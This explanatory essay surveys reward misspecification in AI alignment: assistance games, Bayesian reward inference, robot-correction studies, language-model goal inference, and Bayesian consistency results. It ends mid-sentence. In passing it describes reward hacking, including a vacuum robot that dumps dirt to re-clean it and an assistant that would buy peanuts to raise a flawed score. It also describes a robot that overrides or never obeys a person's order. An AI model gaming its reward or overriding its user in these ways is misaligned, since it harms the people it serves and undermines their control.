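# Do broad learned priors from language models solve reward misspecification?

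## Reward misspecification and the set of goals a system can consider

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an artificial system pursues, or can represent, and what the person it serves wants. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how well they meet a goal. Engineers often write these rules by hand and often get them wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, retell a textbook case in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call it "incredibly easy" for a designer to make this kind of mistake.

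One response to reward misspecification is to stop writing the reward by hand and have the system learn it from the person. But a system can only settle on a goal that it is able to consider, and the person's true goal may not be among them. Language models seem to reduce this problem, since a model trained on a vast amount of text can state almost any human goal. Some researchers conclude that a system can now consider the true goal. Others answer that a system may be able to state a goal and still give it so little probability that it never asks about it or acts on it. A third group holds that the set of goals a system can consider was never the main difficulty.

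A household example helps distinguish these positions. An assistant tidies a kitchen each night, assuming that every door should be shut and every object in its place. The resident agrees, except that she wants one cupboard door left open, for a reason she has never stated. The assistant shuts that door every night, but her true reward, the reward function that matches what she wants, is highest when only that door is open and every object is in its place.

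### Learning a reward from what a person does

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. The Bayesian version starts from a hypothesis space, which is the set of reward functions that the system can consider, and gives each one a probability before it has any evidence about this person. These starting probabilities are the prior. The system also needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given goal speaks and acts. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the evidence:

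$$P(\theta \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(d \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Here $\theta$ is one reward function, $d$ is what the person did, and $P(\theta)$ is the prior. The human model gives the likelihood $P(d \mid \theta)$, the probability of that behaviour if $\theta$ were the person's goal. The denominator sums over the whole hypothesis space so that the posterior probabilities add up to one.

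Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant gives probability 0.9 to "shut everything" and 0.1 to "shut everything except that door". In the morning the resident opens the door and leaves it open all day. She might do this one day in ten out of forgetfulness if she wanted everything shut, and eight days in ten if she wanted the door open. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.09 for the first goal and 0.08 for the second, so the probability of the second goal rises from 10 per cent to 47 per cent. A second such day raises it to 88 per cent.

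If the prior on the open door is zero, the product is zero every morning, no matter how many mornings there are. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, made this point in an interview with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the 2016 paper. He said a learner can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but can't really recover if the truth lies outside its set of hypotheses.

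Most of this work models the human as noisily rational, meaning that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones but does not always choose the best. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$, where $\beta$ sets how closely her behaviour follows her goal. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

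### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model of a person and a machine who share one reward that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the basic version, in which a human and a robot act in the same world, step by step, and see each other's actions. At the start, the human observes $\theta$, which picks out her reward from a set $\Theta$ of possible rewards. The robot has only a prior over $\theta$, and the human knows that prior. Both then receive whatever reward her $\theta$ assigns to what happens. The robot does not take on her desires as its own. If it has watched her drink coffee every morning, it should make her coffee, since it gains nothing by drinking coffee itself.

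Much good behaviour follows from this arrangement without separate programming. The robot and the person both do better if the robot finds out what she wants, so it has a reason to ask and watch, and she has a reason to teach it. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains assistants by this method in a building game, adds that the robot has nothing to gain from deceiving her, because its score depends on her actual reward and not on the feedback she gives.

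The teaching can be subtle. In an example from the 2016 paper, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. If her $\theta$ is 0.52, she only slightly prefers paperclips. If she simply makes what she likes best, she makes two paperclips, and a robot that started with all values of $\theta$ equally likely infers that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1. On average, values in that range strongly favour paperclips, so the robot makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as near-indifference, she loses 0.04 on her own items but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

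All of this depends on the true reward being realizable, meaning that it lies inside the hypothesis space. Under every $\theta$ between 0 and 1, more stationery is better. No $\theta$ represents the preferences of a person whose drawers are full and who wants neither paperclips nor staples. Whatever she does, the robot will treat it as evidence of how much she values paperclips relative to staples, and it will make at least ninety items.

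*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a fallible person. The robot infers her reward from the orders and may override one that looks like a mistake. In a simplified repeated game, the robot's estimate converges on the true reward if its prior gives that reward any probability above zero and its model of the person is right. In the long run, it follows her orders when they are the best available and corrects them when they are not. If the robot's model lacks some of the features she cares about (a feature is a measurable property of an outcome, such as the height of a cup), the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that follows every order. Adding irrelevant features makes it more obedient.

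They give a small example that shows why. Three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features, and the robot believes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of the two. Except when the actions tie, either the first or the last has the highest reward, whatever the weights. A person who orders the middle action must have a reason that the two features do not capture, and the robot will never carry out her order.

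### What can be wrong

Researchers use the word misspecification for several faults, which call for different repairs.

The true goal may be missing from the hypothesis space. Suppose the designers of the kitchen assistant gave it weights for closed doors, clear worktops and an early finish, but none for any particular door. When the resident reopens her cupboard, the closest explanation available to the assistant is that she cares less about closed doors in general. It may then start leaving drawers ajar all over the kitchen, which she would hate. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that missing features cause many of the failures people worry about in theory and, in his view, many already seen in practice. His example was Facebook, which measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it. Researchers who argue that language models bring the true goal within reach have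 this problem in mind.

Or the goal may be present but have too little prior probability. The assistant can represent the open door but gives it one chance in a billion. With enough evidence, updating by Bayes' rule can still make the goal probable, and the main objection to the optimistic view depends on how much evidence that takes.

The assistant's model of the human may also be wrong. Suppose the assistant gives a fair probability to the possibility that the resident wants the door open, but assumes the resident leaves doors open at random, equally often under either goal. The two likelihoods are then equal and cancel in Bayes' rule, so a month of open doors doesn't change the assistant's beliefs about the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit that the robot's new belief depends on both the action it has just observed and the human's entire policy, because the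 policy determines how likely that action was. Much of the argument that the set of goals was never the main difficulty rests on errors of this sort, since adding goals to the hypothesis space doesn't correct the assistant's misreading of the resident's behaviour.

### Robots corrected by hand

A real robot behaves visibly worse when a person's goal is missing from the set it can consider. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had people push a robot arm by hand while it carried a cup. The arm plans its path by minimising a weighted sum of features, and the weights correspond to $\theta$. After a push, the software infers a path from the push, compares that path's features with those of the planned path, and shifts the weights in the direction of the difference.

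In the leading example from Bobu and colleagues, a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther from her body. The software has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. Her push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the arm learns to move closer to the table, which she didn't intend. Bayesian methods that keep a distribution over the weights fail in the same way. They compare the hypotheses only with one another, so one always ranks highest, and, as Bobu and colleagues point out, they don't test whether any of them is correct.

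Their remedy is to estimate $\beta$, which designers normally fix in advance. If some goal in the space explains a push, the push looks purposeful and $\beta$ comes out high. If no goal explains it, the person appears to be pushing more or less at random, and $\beta$ comes out low under every hypothesis. Estimating $\beta$ and the weights together would take too long for an arm in motion, so they used a shortcut based on effort. Given a push $u$, the software searches for the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have produced the same change in features, and sets

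$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which one can push. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is close to the gentlest way of lowering it, and the estimate is large. Someone who pushes sideways spends far more force than a small drop in height requires, and the estimate is small. The arm then scales its learning by the probability that the push concerned a feature it has. If it is certain of that, it makes the ordinary update, and if it is certain of the opposite it leaves the weights alone.

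To calibrate that probability, the researchers recorded single pushes from twelve people, who were asked to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its tilt. The arm did not learn during these trials. They chose the software's features afterwards, so they could treat the same push as inside or outside the hypothesis space. The estimated $\beta$ was significantly higher for pushes inside it (p = 0.0017).

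The user study also had twelve participants. Each performed four tasks with both the ordinary learning method and the new one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Within each pair, the software had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone saw the desired path beforehand so that they all taught the same goal. The main measure was regret, defined here as the gap between the features of the arm's path and those of the desired path. When people corrected something outside the hypothesis space, the new method had lower regret (p = 0.001). When they corrected something inside it, the two methods did not differ (p = 0.9991), so the new method's caution seems to have done little harm in those tasks.

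In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They did not find that the arm completed the task better (p = 0.348) or understood them better (p = 0.46). This is roughly what one should expect, because the method keeps the arm from learning the wrong thing from a push but doesn't enable it to learn what the person wanted. The woman who wanted more room still does not get it. The sample was also small and fairly uniform, with twelve people aged 18 to 30 from around the campus, ten of whom had a technical background.

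*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole movement. The robot learns after the demonstration, so the researchers had time to compute the full posterior over 19 weightings of three features (efficiency of movement, distance from the table, distance from a laptop) and nine values of $\beta$. Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to the table, past the laptop. When they were told to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations produced high confidence in the correct weighting. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the software had no feature, the posterior was spread almost evenly over all the weightings and concentrated on the lowest values of $\beta$,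 which gives a system good reason to stop and ask.

The method could also fail without warning. When participants moved to a different position beside the arm, with its start and end points unchanged, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it well clear of the laptop. From one of these paths, the software inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Other participants had moved the cup right past the laptop, so pooling all twelve demonstrations lowered the confidence again. The opposite error occurred with a goal the software did have, keeping the cup close to the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, whereas the optimal path drops at once and stays low, so a single demonstration looked like noise, though all twelve together pointed to the right goal.

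A low $\beta$ indicates an error in the system's account of the person, but Bobu and colleagues concede that their method cannot tell whether the error is a missing goal or a wrong model of the human. They also warn that the check weakens as the hypothesis space grows more expressive, because some wrong hypothesis will then explain almost any single push. A more expressive space leaves out fewer goals, but any missing goal is harder to notice and takes many examples of different kinds to find.

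### Language models as a source of goals

Both robot studies relied on a handful of features that the researchers had chosen, and they predate the use of language models to supply the goals. A pretrained language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text, including any sentence that states a goal. After a description of the kitchen, "she wants everything put away" will get a fairly high probability and "she wants the left-hand cupboard open" a low one, though not zero. In this sense the model has an implicit prior over goals, which reflects what people have written. The match is loose, since one goal has many wordings and the probability of a sentence is not quite the probability that a person has the goal. A goal is expressible if the model can state or score it in some form, whatever its probability.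 Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, point out that the original assistance game needs its goals listed in advance, while a shopper's wishes may grow during a conversation from "buy cake ingredients" to a vanilla cake for twelve with no dairy. Their system uses a language model to propose candidate goals in words as the person talks, remove the unlikely ones and rank the rest.

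## The case that language models bring the true goal within reach

The woman who pushed the robot arm away from her body could have told it to keep the cup away from her. The argument for language models begins with the premise that people can put most of what they want into words. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) defend this premise in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* with the example of an assistant that gathers ingredients for a cake. One person needs only eggs, milk, sugar and flour, another can't eat gluten, and a third wants strawberries. They argue that no designer could foresee all of this variation, but that people find it natural to explain such things in conversation.

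The argument also depends on having a system that can use goals expressed in words. A pretrained model can write down goals a person might have and interpret the goals people state. If it is told that a customer avoids gluten, it will suggest gluten-free flour even though nobody programmed a rule about flour.

If both premises hold, the hypothesis space is no longer limited to a short list of goals chosen by a designer. Earlier methods described a goal as a location on a map or a set of weights on chosen features, and they could not represent a goal that didn't fit. A system whose hypotheses are sentences can consider goals that nobody engineered in advance. If every goal a person might have corresponds to some sentence, then the true reward is in the hypothesis space, which makes it realizable. Ma and colleagues claim flexibility but not realizability, which the guarantees of assistance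 games depend on.

An older result also favours broad spaces. In the obedience game of Milli and colleagues, missing features did more harm than superfluous ones. In their example with three actions, the robot could never obey an order for the middle one. Adding a third feature, on which the middle action scores 1 and the others score 0, makes the middle action best whenever the weight on this feature is larger than the absolute values of the other two weights added together. Some possible reward now explains the order, even if the feature has nothing to do with the person's actual reason. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few, and a space of sentences is about as broad as a space of goals can be. However, Milli and colleagues worked with weighted sums of a few features, where little evidence is needed to show that an extra one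 is irrelevant, so their result may not hold for a space containing every goal that anyone could write down.

### A game with an open set of goals

Ma and colleagues give the idea a formal version, which they call an Open-Universe Assistance Game. In the standard game, the state of the world $s_t$ comes with a single $\theta$, which never changes and belongs to a set that the designer fixed beforehand. They borrow a device from planning problems in which a machine does not know how many objects there are, such as a shopping agent that does not know what the shop stocks. They treat the person's goals in the same way and replace the single $\theta$ with a set:

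$$(s_t,\ \theta) \quad\longrightarrow\quad (s_t,\ \{\theta_t^1, \theta_t^2, \ldots\})$$

The number of goals and their content can change at each step, so the game needs a probability for each possible next set of goals as well as for each next state of the world. Each goal $g$ picks out the states $S_g$ that satisfy it. If $G_t$ is the current set of goals, the reward is the number of them that the current state satisfies:

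$$r(s_t, G_t) = \sum_{g \in G_t} \mathbf{1}[s_t \in S_g]$$

This fits the cake shopper, who develops new preferences as she talks. Ma and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked about it instead of recalling one they already had. At the start of the conversation, the shopper may have no view about brands of flour. If so, her true reward is still incomplete, and the assistant has nothing to discover yet on that point.

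Counting satisfied goals keeps the game simple but ignores how much each goal matters. "No dairy" counts the same as a preference for a certain brand, even if the shopper is allergic to dairy. Prohibitions are also a problem because the assistant in the grocery example removes a goal once the shopper's cart satisfies it. An empty cart already satisfies "no dairy", so an assistant that applied this rule to every goal would drop the prohibition before buying anything. A longer goal ("never any dairy, whatever else happens") could convey its importance, but the system would have to interpret the wording correctly.

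Exact inference in such a game is infeasible because the goals are open-ended text. Ma and colleagues offer a practical approximation called GOOD ("GOals from Open-ended Dialogue"). They explicitly do not claim that it is optimal or that it converges, so it has no counterpart to the convergence result of Milli and colleagues.

### How GOOD works

GOOD starts with a single placeholder for any goals it has not yet listed. After each exchange with the user, a language model reads the transcript and the current hypotheses and writes a few new ones. Each hypothesis is a list of up to eight goals, some vague and some specific. For the cake, one list might be "vanilla cake for twelve, no dairy, oat milk" and another "vanilla cake for twelve, no dairy, birthday candles". The model may include things the user has not mentioned but would plausibly want.

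A language model then looks for lists that have become irrelevant, unreasonable or unsafe, or that repeat one another, and GOOD removes them. GOOD also discards lists that lose too often in later comparisons.

For these comparisons, GOOD samples 30 per cent of the possible pairs of lists and prompts a model to pick which list in each pair better represents what the person wants. The winner receives two win points and the loser two loss points. The model can also answer that both lists are equally likely, which gives each one win point, or equally unlikely, which gives each one loss point.

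The points feed a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. A list with $W$ win points and $L$ loss points has $a = W + 1$ and $b = L + 1$, and

$$\text{mean} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}$$

GOOD treats a list as certain enough to act on if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. After two straight wins, a list has $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, so its mean is 0.83, which is too low. A third win raises the mean to 0.875, with a variance of 0.012, so the list passes. A list that has lost once needs eight wins to pass.

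These scores measure how well a list does against the other candidates. They don't add up to one, and several lists can pass together, so they are not posterior probabilities. The calculation uses no explicit prior, so any prior GOOD has is implicit in how the language model compares pairs of lists.

Finally, a language model receives the lists that passed and those that did not, and chooses an action. In the grocery version, it can search the shop, add or remove an item, check the basket with the user, buy, or talk. Its instructions are to act on the lists that passed, and it may ask about the others. The process continues until the task is complete, up to a limit of thirty rounds. A simpler variant skips the tournament and has a model pick the single most likely list.

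The earlier version, in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, stayed closer to Bayes' rule. It prompted a language model to play a person with a particular goal, then used the probability the model assigned to the user's actual words as the likelihood. "I'd like something sweet" is a more likely remark from a person who wants cocoa than from one who wants noodles. The language model therefore supplied the human model as well as the goals. The system also computed this probability for a person with no stated goal. If the user asked for something refreshing and the list held only cocoa and noodles, the remark was most likely to come from the person with no stated goal, so the system proposed new goals. A low $\beta$ served a similar purpose for the robot arm.

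### Results in groceries, robotics and coding

Ma and colleagues wrote ten user profiles for grocery shopping, ten for a simulated household robot and ten for Python coding, and added five small repair jobs from public software projects. One profile describes Zoe, a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who loves lemon drizzle cake, and another describes someone who chooses dinner by tarot. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to play each user, following the profile but not revealing the preferences straight away. The two comparison systems kept no list of goals and worked instead from the conversation, one using the full text and the other a summary.

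In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the comparison systems on the final cart, action list or code, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The differences were larger in robotics and coding, where few outcomes would satisfy the user, than in groceries, where many carts would. This way of counting is lenient because Ma and colleagues tried seven configurations of GOOD, each with a different combination of small OpenAI models, but only one of each comparison system, so GOOD had more chances to come out ahead by luck.

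Language models did most of the judging, using written rubrics. As a check, Ma and colleagues had people recruited through Prolific rate a subset of runs made with an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. The raters scored carts in the grocery tests and actions in the robot tests.

| Test and system | Human raters (%) | Language model judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries, whole conversation | 65.1 | 76.2 |
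| Groceries, GOOD with pairwise comparisons | 74.8 | 81.6 |
| Groceries, GOOD with a single pick | 76.8 | 83.8 |
| Robot, whole conversation | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| Robot, GOOD with pairwise comparisons | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| Robot, GOOD with a single pick | 61.9 | 48.1 |

GOOD received higher scores from both people and models. Ma and colleagues report that the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot. Correlating the averages in the table gives the same figures, so each correlation appears to be based on only three data points. The model judge's scores for the two robot versions of GOOD differed by 28 points, while the human raters' scores differed by less than two. The human scores are the better evidence, and they put GOOD ahead by about 10 to 12 points in groceries and 18 to 20 in robotics.

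An agent that writes down what it thinks the user wants seems to serve a talkative user better than one that only rereads the conversation. The experiments can't test whether people can put their goals into words, because every simulated user began as a written description of its preferences, such as a paragraph about Zoe's taste in cake. In a separate test of the ranking step alone, the results also depended heavily on whether the list included the right goal.

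### Goals written as programs

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses programs rather than sentences as hypotheses. A robot sees one to three demonstrations of a task without a description. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes short Python programs that might capture the demonstrator's goal. Each program takes the objects in a scene and returns what a planner should achieve, in what order and under which constraints. If the task is to put the utensils upright in a pot in order of size, a correct program finds the utensils, sorts them and returns the sequence. The same program also works on another table with different utensils.

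The scoring approximates Bayes' rule:

$$p(E \mid D) \propto p(E) \prod_{k} p(\tau_k \mid x_k, E)$$

Here $E$ is a program, $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $\tau_k$ is the movement in demonstration $k$, and $x_k$ is the scene in which it began. In the human model, the demonstrator is noisily rational at two levels. The demonstrator tends to choose a plan that can succeed in many easy ways, and then to carry it out with low-effort movements. Under this model, a detour is evidence of an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available.

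The score also favours programs under which the demonstration is likely. Suppose the demonstrator keeps a mug upright all the way to its coaster. A program that only requires the mug to end up on the coaster also allows many movements that tip it, so the upright mug would be a coincidence. Requiring the mug to stay upright rules out those movements and makes the demonstration more likely. The system returns the scores to the vision-language model, with notes on which parts of each program failed, and the model writes improved versions.

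Zandonati and colleagues tested a real robot arm on four long sorting and tidying tasks. From a single demonstration, the system recovered the intended program for three of the four, according to human judges. Its planned behaviour in new scenes met the demonstrator's goal 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. When the researchers removed the planner's scoring and relied on the vision-language model's reasoning alone, the success rate fell from 57 per cent to 10, and the system recovered none of the intended programs. Python can express the right program with or without the scoring, so most of the gain came from checking candidate programs against the demonstrator's behaviour rather than from having a large hypothesis space.

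Success rates were also higher with the scoring in a simpler two-dimensional test with more tasks. On 25 tasks about where to move objects, three demonstrations led to success in 59 per cent of trials with the scoring and 22 per cent without it. On ten harder tasks with counting and conditions, the rates were 24 and 14 per cent, a difference not much larger than the measurement uncertainty.

A program is closer than a sentence to a goal that a machine can pursue, because a planner can run it in a new room. But the program doesn't always define what counts as success by itself. Programs in this system can query a vision-language model as they run, for instance to decide which objects are fluffy. Such a program is only as good as the model's ability to recognize fluffy objects in a room it has never seen.

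### From a sentence to a reward function

A reward function scores every outcome. A sentence scores none until someone, or something, interprets it. Write $M(x, s)$ for the score that a language model gives when asked how well outcome $s$ fits the statement $x$. The system's real hypothesis space is the set of functions $M(x, \cdot)$, one for each statement it can consider. For the true reward $R^*$ to be realizable, there must be some statement $x$ such that

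$$M(x, s) = R^*(s) \quad \text{for every outcome } s$$

including outcomes that nobody has thought of yet. This is much more demanding than the requirement that the person can say what she wants.

If the resident who wants one cupboard door left open finally says so, her instruction is enough on ordinary nights. But it doesn't settle what to do when a friend comes to stay with a toddler and there is bleach in the cupboard. If she leaves the door open so that the cat can sleep inside, she would probably move the bleach and keep the door open. If she is airing a damp shelf, she would shut the door for the weekend. Her instruction fits both reasons, and a month of ordinary nights would not show which one is hers. A longer instruction that includes the reason would help with the toddler but may not cover the next surprise.

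The grocery experiment offers a sharper example, in which Zoe's profile says that she is allergic to nuts. To turn her profile into a score out of ten, Ma and colleagues wrote a rubric that gives 40 per cent of the weight to eight essential ingredients, 20 per cent to useful additions, 10 per cent to extras and 30 per cent to the absence of forbidden items. One forbidden item reduces the score for that last part from 10 to 3. A cart with all eight essentials and nothing else therefore scores 7. If the assistant adds yogurt, berries and a bag of peanuts, the score rises to 7.9, which the rubric rounds to 8. The profile stated the allergy clearly, but the researchers introduced an error when they turned it into numbers. An assistant that pursued this score would have reason to buy the peanuts if they came with the yogurt and berries.

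A defender of the argument can answer that a good language model would not make that mistake if asked which cart suited Zoe. Matthew Barnett made a similar argument about human values in general in 2023, addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long warned about the difficulty of controlling advanced AI. Barnett separated the problem of specifying a function that reflects human values about as faithfully as an ordinary person's judgement from the problem of getting a powerful system to care about maximising it. He thought GPT-4 had made the specification problem look easier than the institute had portrayed it. One could ask the model whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer that people could read, and he thought later models that also handle images could serve as an adequate value function. He did not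 claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the institute had expected machines to be unable to understand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of, and that getting a goal into a system's preferences was a separate and harder problem than getting it into its predictions. Bensinger asked how GPT-4's answers would help anyone direct a far more capable system, and compared the proposal to phoning a stranger to ask what is good. Soares accepted that GPT-4 could answer ethical questions about as well as ordinary people, but denied that such answers identify something worth optimising without limit, because small flaws in a model's picture of human judgement could lead to large differences in the result. He also said that specifying values was the smaller part of the problem, and that careful people might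 manage it indirectly, by pointing a system at whatever humans would settle on instead of describing it.

Barnett's standard for $M$ is that it judges outcomes about as well as a person does, while Soares's is that it would stay right under a very powerful search for high scores. Most of the time, a household assistant may need to meet only Barnett's standard, although even a modest system that searches for high scores can find outcomes that its judge overrates. Neither standard fully covers what one particular person wants. A model can learn from text that an allergy matters more than yogurt, because almost everyone agrees on that, but general knowledge of human values doesn't reveal which cupboard the resident wants open.

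People cannot put other preferences into words. The resident may walk into a kitchen that feels wrong and be unable to say why. In their earlier paper, Ma and colleagues criticize the noisily rational model on the grounds that people can be unaware of what they value. This lack of awareness also limits what a system can learn by asking people to explain themselves.

A language model could sometimes put her preference into words. It might suggest that she likes to see the blue plates from the table, and she might recognise this as true though she would never have thought of it. Or she could show the assistant what she wants, as the demonstrators did in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, where nobody described the task to the robot. But that system's built-in vocabulary covers relations such as one object being in or on another, and constraints such as keeping an object upright. It could probably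 learn that the plates go on the open shelf. If her preference were instead about how the room looks in the evening, the demonstration would contain little that the planner could use.

The sentence "arrange the kitchen as she likes it" covers all of these cases, including the toddler's visit, the cat and the preferences she can't describe, and any language model can write it. In that sense the true goal could always be expressed. But to score a kitchen against this sentence, the model must already know what she likes, which is what the assistant was trying to find out. Soares's indirect approach has the same problem on a larger scale, since a system given such a pointer still has to work out what people would settle on.

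The argument is strongest when a designer has left something out. A robot with a language model can consider the goal of keeping a cup away from someone's body even if no engineer thought to include that distance. If a person can state her goal and competent readers would agree on what it means, the hypothesis space contains the true reward for most practical purposes. For tacit preferences and unforeseen situations, it may contain only approximations. More evidence from ordinary nights will then favour the approximation that best explains her behaviour on those nights, which may still be wrong about the toddler.

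## The objection that a goal can be expressible and still have too little probability

Suppose a sentence captures everything the resident wants from her kitchen, and a language model scores every possible kitchen against it exactly as she would. Her true reward is then realizable. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, makes clear that realizability requires only that the prior give the truth some probability above zero, however small. A goal with a probability of one in a trillion meets this condition.

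The objection is that an assistant can be able to express a person's goal and still give it too little probability to be useful. The assistant has limited time with any one person, and some of its decisions come up only once. If the resident's goal starts at one chance in a trillion, the assistant may spend weeks behaving as though the goal were impossible, shutting the door every night and never asking about it.

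A broad hypothesis space also makes tiny probabilities unavoidable. Probabilities over competing goals add up to one, so at most a hundred goals can have a probability of 1 per cent or more, and at most a million can have one in a million or more. A designer who lists three goals can give each a substantial probability, but a model that can express anything a person might want has to spread the same total over far more goals, and most will get almost nothing. The model now includes the resident's goal, but the probability may be so small that for the first few weeks she might not notice any difference from a model that leaves it out.

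### How much evidence a small prior costs

To compare a rare goal with the usual one, divide Bayes' rule for the rare goal by Bayes' rule for the usual goal. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{P(\text{rare} \mid d)}{P(\text{usual} \mid d)} = \frac{P(\text{rare})}{P(\text{usual})} \times \frac{P(d \mid \text{rare})}{P(d \mid \text{usual})}$$

Evidence multiplies the odds between two goals by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each goal. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits of evidence, so one bit doubles the odds. Bits from separate nights add up, provided that what she does on one night doesn't depend on the night before once her goal is fixed. A goal with prior $p$ starts at odds of about $p$ to 1 against a nearly certain rival, so it needs about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to reach even odds.

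In the kitchen, suppose that the resident leaves the door open on 80 per cent of nights if she wants it open, and on 20 per cent if she wants everything shut. An open door then multiplies the odds of the rare goal by four, which is two bits, and a shut door divides them by four. If she has the rare goal, a night yields on average

$$0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

The table gives the average wait before the rare goal becomes as probable as a usual goal that starts at 0.9. The last column assumes a faint habit instead of a clear one, so that she leaves the door open on 55 per cent of nights under one goal and 45 per cent under the other.

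| Prior of the rare goal | Bits needed | Nights, clear habit | Nights, faint habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.5 | 5 to 6 | about 220 |
| 1 in a million | 19.8 | 16 to 17 | about 680 |
| 1 in a billion | 29.7 | about 25 | about 1,030 |
| 0 | no amount is enough | never | never |

A given household may need more or fewer nights than the average. Four open nights in a row would be enough to bring the goal at 1 in 100 to even odds, but each night she absent-mindedly shuts the door cancels an open one. Getting from even odds to being close to sure, at 99 to 1 in favour of the rare goal, takes another 6.6 bits, or five to six more nights of the clear habit.

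The quality of the evidence affects the wait more here than the size of the prior does. Cutting the prior by a factor of ten thousand, from one in a hundred to one in a million, makes the wait three times longer. Replacing the clear habit with the faint one makes it about forty times longer, so the assistant needs most of a year even for a goal it considered moderately unlikely.

The calculation also understates the assistant's difficulty because it includes only two goals. A language model can express many others that would lead the resident to leave the door open, such as letting the cat in or airing the shelf. Seeing the door open multiplies the probability of each of these goals by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. Those odds change only on a night when the goals would lead her to act differently, such as the night of the toddler's visit.

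### When Bayesian learning finds the truth

With unlimited evidence, even a tiny prior probability on the truth is often enough. Statisticians call Bayesian learning consistent if the posterior concentrates around the truth as evidence grows without limit, and they have worked out when this happens.

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved the most general result in 1949. According to Miller's *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018), the observations must be independent draws from a single distribution, and different hypotheses must predict different distributions. Under these conditions, if the truth is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges on it with probability one. Convergence can still fail for a set of truths to which the prior gives probability zero, and the theorem doesn't identify that set. Critics have pointed out that the theorem holds even for a prior that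 puts all its weight on one hypothesis, although the posterior then never converges on any other truth. Miller thinks the critics overlook how useful the theorem is when the prior is sensibly chosen, but grants that it doesn't guarantee convergence on any particular truth.

Doob's theorem gives a fairly strong guarantee when the space of goals consists of sentences. All possible sentences can be numbered, and a set with prior probability one must include every sentence with nonzero probability. The theorem therefore covers every goal that such a sentence states exactly, however improbable, if no other goal in the space predicts the same behaviour. But the cat goal and the damp-shelf goal predict the same behaviour on ordinary nights. The posterior then converges on the group of goals that fit, and the prior alone determines how probability is divided within that group.

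Doob's guarantee might satisfy a designer who regards residents as random draws from the prior, but one resident with an odd goal needs a guarantee about that goal. Schwartz supplied one in 1965, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits per observation by which the data favour the truth over a rival. In the kitchen it was 1.2 bits a night. The prior must give some probability to hypotheses within any distance of the truth, however small, on this measure, and the data must be able to separate the truth from hypotheses farther away. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes this as an improvement on Doob because it secures consistency at every truth that meets these conditions. The conditions can't always be met. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) gives a model in which no prior can meet the requirement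 about nearby hypotheses.

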